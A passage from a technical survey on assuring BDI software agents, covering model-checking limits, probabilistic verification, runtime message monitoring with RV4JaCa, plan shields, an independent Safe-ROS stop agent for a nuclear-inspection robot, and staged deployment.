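In the runs listed in the satellite table, AJPF explored only about one to seven states a second, because each step of the agent takes many Java instructions and Java PathFinder executes them slowly. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check two robots that collect and burn garbage on a 5 × 5 grid, and it took nine hours to explore 23,655 states. An earlier version of the same check, which translated the agents into the input language of the model checker Spin, had covered 333,413 states in 65 seconds. But translation is laborious and can introduce errors, and the proof then applies to the translated program rather than the original. In the 2011 experiments, the number of states also grew exponentially as the researchers added agents to a simple auction.

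An agent's percepts affect the size of the search as much as its plans do. The basic cruise-control agent has four yes/no inputs, so the model checker has 16 combinations to try each time the inputs can change. An agent with 20 such inputs would have over a million combinations.

In 2014 Winikoff and Cranefield judged that model checking was limited to small systems, and work published since then gives little reason to revise this. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) still describes the verification of intelligent agents as often infeasible because of state explosion, and offers a tool that simplifies the model to reduce the number of states. Work on new languages continues, for example in *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024). The main example in *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu, 2025) is a submarine with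 ten plans, whose model has only 211 states but took almost three minutes to build. In a second example, a surveillance drone, both the number of states and the building time grew exponentially.

None of these programs is nearly as large as the Daimler workflow, which has 85 plans. The 2014 judgement therefore still seems right for whole programs of industrial size. But the evidence is a lack of larger published examples, and a company could have checked a larger agent without publishing the result. A developer can get a better estimate by checking one part of the program and measuring how the number of states grows as percepts are added.

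### Failure handling and the order of plans

Some early proofs left out failure recovery, which causes most of the difficulty in testing. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2022) object in *Modelling and verifying BDI agents with bigraphs* that many approaches translate a simplified BDI language, without failure recovery, into an existing model checker. For the 21-goal tree, this simplification would mean checking a program with 742 paths instead of 24.6 trillion.

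Their alternative covers the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN), a BDI language that includes failure recovery. They represent the agent as a bigraph, a diagram of nested and linked objects that the computer scientist Robin Milner devised. Beliefs, plans and intentions are objects in the diagram, and each rule of the language becomes a series of rules for redrawing part of the diagram. When the agent selects a plan, the diagram keeps the unused plans as backups, and another rule starts one of them if the selected plan gets stuck. The program BigraphER applies the rules in every possible way to find all the reachable states. The researchers also proved that their redrawing rules match CAN's own rules. The method does not allow recursive plans, so a robot that posts "reach the door" again after each step would need a different design.

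Xu, Archibald and Sevegnani (2025), in *CAN-Verify*, present a tool that automates the whole process. The user can write "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_work holds", and the tool turns this into a formula:

```
A [ F ("at_work") ]
```

Here A means "in all executions" and F means "eventually". The tool recognises only a few fixed sentence patterns, although experienced users can write formulas directly. In the example, an agent drives to work if it has a car. If it has no car, it takes the bus when there is no strike and walks when there is one. The user lists three sets of starting beliefs, one for each case, and the tool checks them all. But if the agent has no car and no belief about a strike either way, no plan applies. The three listed cases don't include this one, so the check would miss it.

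Xu and colleagues also point out that Gwendolen always selects the first applicable plan, while the definitions of BDI languages usually allow any applicable plan. If the go-home agent always tried the train, then the bicycle, then the bus, it would have 25 paths instead of 165. A proof for that order is adequate if the deployed agent uses the same order, but not if the developer later moves the plans to a platform that chooses differently. A proof in CAN-Verify covers every order the language allows, but an error in the deployed interpreter could still make the agent behave differently.

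### Adding probabilities

Nobody can prove that a submarine will always find a pipeline, but a developer can calculate how likely it is to do so. Archibald, Calder and colleagues, in *Probabilistic BDI Agents*, added probabilistic actions to CAN, and the 2025 submarine study adds uncertain beliefs. The submarine has to find a pipe on the seabed, survey it and report back, and it can do each task at any of three depths. These are the chances that each task goes well:

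| Task | Far above the seabed | Middle | Near the seabed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the pipe | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Survey without damaging the thruster | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Get the report through | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Using the probabilistic model checker PRISM, Archibald and colleagues found that the best strategy is to search near the seabed and do the other two tasks far above it. The highest probability of mission success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The calculation omits the third task because the agent counts the mission as successful once it has sent the report, even if the report never arrives. When they also required the agent to believe that the report had arrived, the highest probability fell to 0.73.

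The lowest probability of success is zero. The paper suggests that the submarine might search from too far up and miss the pipe, but its figures indicate that every search from that height fails, including the 40% that detect the pipe. The agent starts with three units of evidence that it has not found the pipe. Detecting the pipe from far above adds three units of evidence that it has, which leaves a tie, so the agent still doesn't believe it has found the pipe and cannot start the survey. A developer who saw only the highest probability of success would miss this problem.

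The probabilities in the table are illustrative. For a real submarine, someone would have to measure them, and the calculated result could be no more reliable than the measurements.

### Missing properties and unfaithful models

A proof covers only the properties that someone thought to state. A traffic agent that sets every light to green, for example, would satisfy the property that every driver eventually gets a green light.

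If an environment model allows events that can't happen, the checker may report false alarms. The model in the cruise-control study, for instance, let the driver brake and accelerate at the same time, although a faulty sensor might really report that. If the model leaves out events that can happen, the checker may miss faults, which is worse. Archibald, Calder and colleagues, in *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, observe that most approaches analyse an agent in only a subset of its possible environments. The satellite study reduces this danger by listing which percepts each proof allowed, so a reviewer can see that only the x thruster could break in the second check. But the researchers chose the percepts by hand and would like to automate this step so that nobody overlooks one.

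### Combining proofs with tests

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report published in June 2026 on a workshop held two years earlier, includes a method for choosing verification techniques. Assessors rate a system from 0 to 5 on ten criteria:

- how open its environment is, how uncertain that environment is, and how much change to expect
- the risk from a failure and the strictness of regulation
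- the complexity of the software, hardware and perception
- how much control people have and how quickly they would have to take over

They plot the ratings on a chart, do the same for each technique, and look for a technique whose shape fits the system's. The nuclear-store rover, for example, would score low on openness and high on risk. The method is not ready for routine use, because the workshop group charted its case studies but not the techniques, and it describes its ratings as subjective. The criteria are still a reasonable checklist for a first discussion between a developer and a regulator.

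The report's advice on dividing up the work is more useful. The developer writes down what each component guarantees and what it assumes about the others, then verifies each component with whichever technique suits it best. For the rover, tests might support a guarantee that the reported position is accurate to within 20 centimetres. A proof about the agent could assume this accuracy and establish that the agent never chooses a waypoint too close to a drum. Trials would then have to show that the motors follow the chosen route. How to combine a proof and a set of test results into a single level of confidence remains an open question.

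Tests also have to cover whatever lies outside the model, including the software that turns sensor readings into beliefs, the interpreter on its real hardware and the physical effects of actions. One of the workshop's case studies, on a robot arm for catching space debris, combined proofs about the arm's software with simulation and a physical testbed. Some requirements that seemed to be met in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware.

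A proof can still make testing more efficient, because the tester can concentrate on the proof's assumptions instead of covering every order in which plans might fail. For example, 299 successful switches of a fuel line, in independent trials under realistic conditions, would support a claim that switching fails less than 1% of the time, but would not establish the satellite proof's assumption that it always works. The developer would have to add failed switches to the model and rerun the check, or monitor the fuel lines in service.

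## Limiting the harm from untested behaviour

Any large BDI agent will be deployed with some behaviour that has been neither tested nor proved correct. The developer can still reduce the amount of such behaviour and limit the damage it can do.

### Designing a smaller behaviour space

Winikoff and Cranefield consider limiting the design by keeping goal-plan trees shallow and sparse, or by switching off failure handling. They have doubts about the first because an agent's flexibility comes from its large number of behaviours, and they reject the second because the agent could no longer recover from failures. Both objections are fair, but how much the agent loses depends heavily on where in the tree the developer removes alternatives.

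The table shows the results of their formulas for variants of the three-layer, 21-goal tree. The values in the last column hold if every plan stays applicable and each action independently fails 5% of the time.

| Layers in which goals have two plans | Paths | Runs in which the top goal fails |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 24.6 trillion | 3.2% |
| Top and middle | 1,535,202 | 5.2% |
| Top and bottom | 1,690,112 | 14.1% |
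| Middle and bottom | 4,068,227 | 17.9% |
| Top only | 366 | 23.7% |
| None | 14 | 48.7% |
| All three, but no failure handling | 742 | 48.7% |

Removing the second plan from the bottom goals divides the number of paths by 16 million, while the failure rate rises only from 3.2% to 5.2%. At a thousand tests a second, running every test would then take 26 minutes. A second plan at the bottom backs up a single action, while one near the top backs up everything beneath it. But when a high-level plan fails, the agent has usually done more already, so more things may be out of place when it tries again.

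Removing a plan makes an agent less flexible, which the failure rates don't measure. Without its bicycle plan, the go-home agent has 42 paths instead of 165 and can no longer leave the bicycle at the office, but it also can't get home when the trains and buses both stop. Switching off failure handling at least still lets the agent choose a plan that suits the circumstances.

A shallow tree has a different drawback, because its long, flat plans fix details at the start that an agent with a deep tree would choose later, using its latest beliefs. A developer could move those choices into "if" statements inside the plans, but the tester would still have to cover them.

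Developers can also make the agent stop and call for help after a fixed number of failed actions. For the full 21-goal tree, a program that stops at the sixth failure would enforce the five-failure limit described earlier, which left few enough paths for a fast simulator. The agent will sometimes stop when one more attempt would have worked, and the stopping rule also needs testing.

Developers can simplify the interpreter as well as the tree. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) proposes LISA, a BDI architecture that drops the distinction between beliefs and goals and avoids Jason's sets of intentions, partly to simplify verification at design time. This may make model checking easier, but it doesn't remove any of the alternatives a programmer writes into the plan library.

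### Monitoring messages with RV4JaCa

Runtime verification checks stated properties while the system runs. A monitor follows only the run in progress, so the number of other paths through the program doesn't matter. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) cites experiments with one monitoring formalism in which the monitoring work usually grew in proportion to the length of the run.

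Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022), in *RV4JaCa*, add monitoring to JaCaMo, a framework that combines Jason agents with tools for programming their environment and organisation. It works as follows:

1. A component called the Sniffer observes every message between agents.
2. A second component turns each message into a record of its sender, receiver, type and content, and sends the record to a monitor, which can run on another computer.
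3. The monitor compares the record with a property that the developer wrote in Runtime Monitoring Language (RML). It replies "violated" or "unknown". It never replies "satisfied", because a later message could still break the rule.
4. After a violation, RV4JaCa can add a belief to a special Monitor agent, whose plans can then warn the other agents.

One of the published properties requires every question to receive an answer before anyone sends another message:

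```
Main = {let ag1, ag2; question(ag1, ag2) answer(ag2, ag1)}*;
```

The first question determines which agents *ag1* and *ag2* stand for. The monitor then accepts only an answer in the opposite direction, and the star allows the exchange to repeat with any pair of agents. As written, the rule would also flag an agent that consults another before answering, which may be good behaviour. Developers therefore need to try their properties on correct runs too.

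The demonstration is a chatbot that helps hospital staff allocate beds. After the chatbot returns the result of checking a proposed allocation, a second property requires the user to decide what to do with it before changing the subject. In a log from *RV4JaCa*, the chatbot suggests a bed for one patient and asks the user to confirm, but the user asks whether a different bed would suit a different patient. The monitor reports a violation, and the chatbot replies that it first needs an answer to its earlier question.

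Detection can come too late. In the same log, another agent had already begun to check the second bed when the report of the violation appeared. This did no harm because the agent was only looking something up. If the message had been an order for a robot to move a drum, the robot might have started before the warning arrived.

Engelmann, Ferrando and colleagues (2023) repeated earlier tests with real hospital data and staff for *RV4JaCa*, the extended version of the study, to see whether monitoring would noticeably slow the chatbot and whether the warning would arrive before its next reply. They did not run specific performance tests, so developers have no measured delay from the study to compare with a robot's deadline. The Monitor agent they supply also takes no action after a violation unless a developer has programmed a response. RV4JaCa can save messages for checking after the run,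 which uses fewer resources but can't prevent anything during the run.

RV4JaCa checks only messages, and checking what agents believe or intend is left for future work. The go-home agent sends no messages, so RV4JaCa would have nothing to check when the agent tries to ride a bicycle that isn't there. To monitor the rover's folded mast, a developer would first have to realise that its position matters. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* quotes the view that specifying what to monitor is "the biggest bottleneck" in using runtime verification.

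### Holding back a plan before it breaks a rule

A monitor can prevent a violation only if it can intervene. In *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields*, Ferrando and Cardoso let a programmer attach a property, called a shield, to a plan. If the next step would break the property, the interpreter suspends the intention until it is safe to continue. In an earlier design of theirs, the agent looked for an alternative path instead.

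Suppose the rover's plan is to send a controller a request to open a door and then post the goal "drive through". A shield could stop the rover from adopting that goal until it believes the door is open. If the controller is slow, the rover waits instead of abandoning the patrol.

These shields check beliefs and goals, not actions, because the effects of actions are often irreversible and general recovery from them is difficult. The shields also create behaviour that needs testing. While the rover waits for permission, it may block the aisle, and the beliefs that justified its plan may become false. The developer should test both late permission and permission that never arrives.

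### A separate agent that can stop the robot

The safest supervisor is one that doesn't depend on the agent it supervises. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, designed one for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot's navigation uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for connecting robot software, and its route-planning software is unverified. A separate BDI agent in Gwendolen watches for one hazard and has only one plan:

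```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

The robot's laser scanner measures the distance to surrounding objects. If the smallest reading is below 5 cm, a Java program gives the agent the percept "too_close". The agent then sends a stop signal to a third program, which normally passes speed commands from the navigation software to the motors. After a stop signal, it replaces those commands with zero.

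Benjumea and colleagues checked two parts of this chain. They used the model checker AJPF to show that if the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. They also used Dafny, a language with an automatic prover, to model the program between navigation and the motors, and proved that the model outputs zero speed whenever a stop is in force and otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

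They then sent the robot to three inspection points and back, in a simulated waste store and in a laboratory with cones and barrels. In simulation, the safety agent intervened so often that they adjusted the navigation settings, and it still intervened several times after that. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. The paper does not give the number of trials, so the result can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

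The proofs establish less than they seem to:

- **The first may be empty.** The printed extract of the environment model supplies "stopped" at random but never "too_close". If the full model is the same, the agent never believes it is too close, and the property holds whatever its plan does. The plan is short enough to check by eye, but in a larger agent the same slip could hide a real fault.
- The agent adds the belief "stopped" itself after sending the signal. Nothing in the proof depends on whether the wheels have stopped turning.
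- The property has no deadline, but at half a metre per second the robot covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second. Scanning, reasoning and braking all have to fit into that time.
- According to the paper, normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive. In the Dafny model, a stop lasts until a message cancels it, so the proof doesn't cover how the robot starts again.

The two systems also shared a computer and a laser scanner. Benjumea and colleagues used this setup for a proof of concept and intend to use separate hardware in a final version. Until then, a dirty scanner could give the navigation software and the safety agent bad data at the same time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns of the same danger when a safety filter uses the same corrupted camera images as the planner.

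Stopping is not always safe, because the robot might stop next to a radiation source or across an emergency exit. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore treats the decision to withhold a command separately from what the robot does next, and notes that a safe stop doesn't mean the task can continue. Benjumea and colleagues want their agent to be able to guide the robot back to a door. They acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could enforce the current rule, so a BDI agent is worthwhile only for more complex responses like this one.

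Despite these gaps, the architecture handles a large behaviour space better than any monitor that depends on the main agent's reports. If the supervisor can detect a hazard and stop the robot in time, it doesn't matter which of 24.6 trillion paths the main agent took. This works only for dangers that a few sensors can measure. The safety agent could keep the rover away from a drum, but it would do nothing about a radiation reading taken from the wrong height.

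### The comparison with pilots and surgeons

Winikoff and Cranefield's last option is to "proceed with caution". They accept that BDI agents are generally robust, but also that nobody can assure their behaviour in every situation. They argue that humans are similar, since an examiner can certify a pilot or surgeon without knowing how that person will act in every emergency. The surrounding system therefore needs precautions, such as double-checking or a co-pilot, where mistakes could have dire consequences.

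The comparison with human professionals is a good answer to anyone who demands a test of every path before deployment, since no profession could meet that standard. It also supports taking precautions against untested behaviour. But it gives much less support to the idea that passing an examination should count for as much with a program as with a person.

Copies of a program have the same faults, so a second copy that receives the same inputs adds no protection against them. A fleet of 1,000 rovers running the same program could all fail on the same day if a change at every site triggers the same fault. A human co-pilot does add protection, because people who pass the same examination still differ from one another. If one pilot in 100 would fail in a rare situation, and the co-pilot's weaknesses are independent, both would fail in one case in 10,000. The true figure will be higher because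 real pilots share some training.

Copying also has advantages. A developer can run a program through millions of simulated emergencies, more than any pilot could complete, and one repair can fix the whole fleet. Both are reasons to demand more testing of a program than of a person.

An examiner can also assume much about a person without testing it. A surgeon who passes will know that an instrument left in another room is not on the tray, but the go-home agent can pass every test that starts at the office and still try to ride a bicycle it left behind. Human experts have blind spots too, but examiners have long experience of how people fail and can choose questions to match. A few successful tests of a new program are much weaker evidence of how it will behave in the untested situations between them.

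A person may also notice something odd and ask for help. A BDI agent does this only if someone has programmed it to, for instance with a plan that calls an operator when no other plan applies. Even then, the agent will not call the operator if it wrongly believes that one of its ordinary plans will work.

### Releasing the agent in stages

A cautious release limits where the agent can work and what it can do until there is evidence for allowing more. For the rover, a developer and site company could proceed in this order:

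1. **Restrict the conditions.** Start with one aisle, a fixed arrangement of drums and no people nearby. Enforce these limits with gates or a separate control, because an agent with a wrong belief about its position may cross a boundary that exists only in its plans.

2. **Provide a fallback and test it.** Decide what the rover should do after a stop at each point on its route and who will recover it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests human approval before irreversible actions, although this adds cost and slows the system. The same survey points out that strict runtime rules can block harmless behaviour. The site company should count unnecessary stops, since staff may start to bypass a safeguard that keeps interrupting them.

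3. **Log choices as well as results.** For each goal, record the relevant beliefs, the applicable plans, the plan the agent chose and the outcome of each action. Add measurements from outside the agent, such as the rover's position from a fixed camera. Compare the sequences in the log with those in the tests, and add tests for any new ones. For robots that use ROS, *Runtime Verification and Field based Testing for ROS based Robotic Systems* offers guidelines on designing the software to make this kind of monitoring and field testing easier.

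4. **Extend the limits gradually.** Change one condition at a time, such as allowing a second aisle or people at a distance. Correct patrols in the first aisle are weak evidence about an aisle with a different floor or more obstacles, so each extension needs its own sample.

5. **Assure the agent again after every change to its plans.** Even a new plan that works well by itself can run after failures of plans that the developer didn't touch.

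The fifth step doesn't require repeating everything. Suppose a developer adds a taxi plan with two actions to the go-home agent. The developer can keep the old unit tests of unchanged plans but has to test the new plan and how it combines with the others. If every plan stays applicable, covering each case where one plan fails at some step and the agent then tries another takes 33 tests instead of 18. The 15 new tests cover the taxi plan before and after each of the other plans. The developer must also rerun any proof about the whole agent and take a fresh random sample before making a claim about its failure rate. A change to the interpreter, a sensor or the site can invalidate the evidence even if the plans stay the same.

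Some researchers want agents to change their own plans in service. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) proposes marking an action as "suspect" when it starts to fail and "deprecated" after repeated failures, so the agent can stop relying on it. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents Updating Action Descriptions and Plans* describes a system that looks for patterns of failure in the logs, updates its description of the failing action and uses an automated planner to patch the affected plans. This could keep a rover working when a motor wears out, but each patch produces an untested program. During a limited release, the rover should use its fallback when an action becomes suspect, and the developer should test the patch before the rover runs it.
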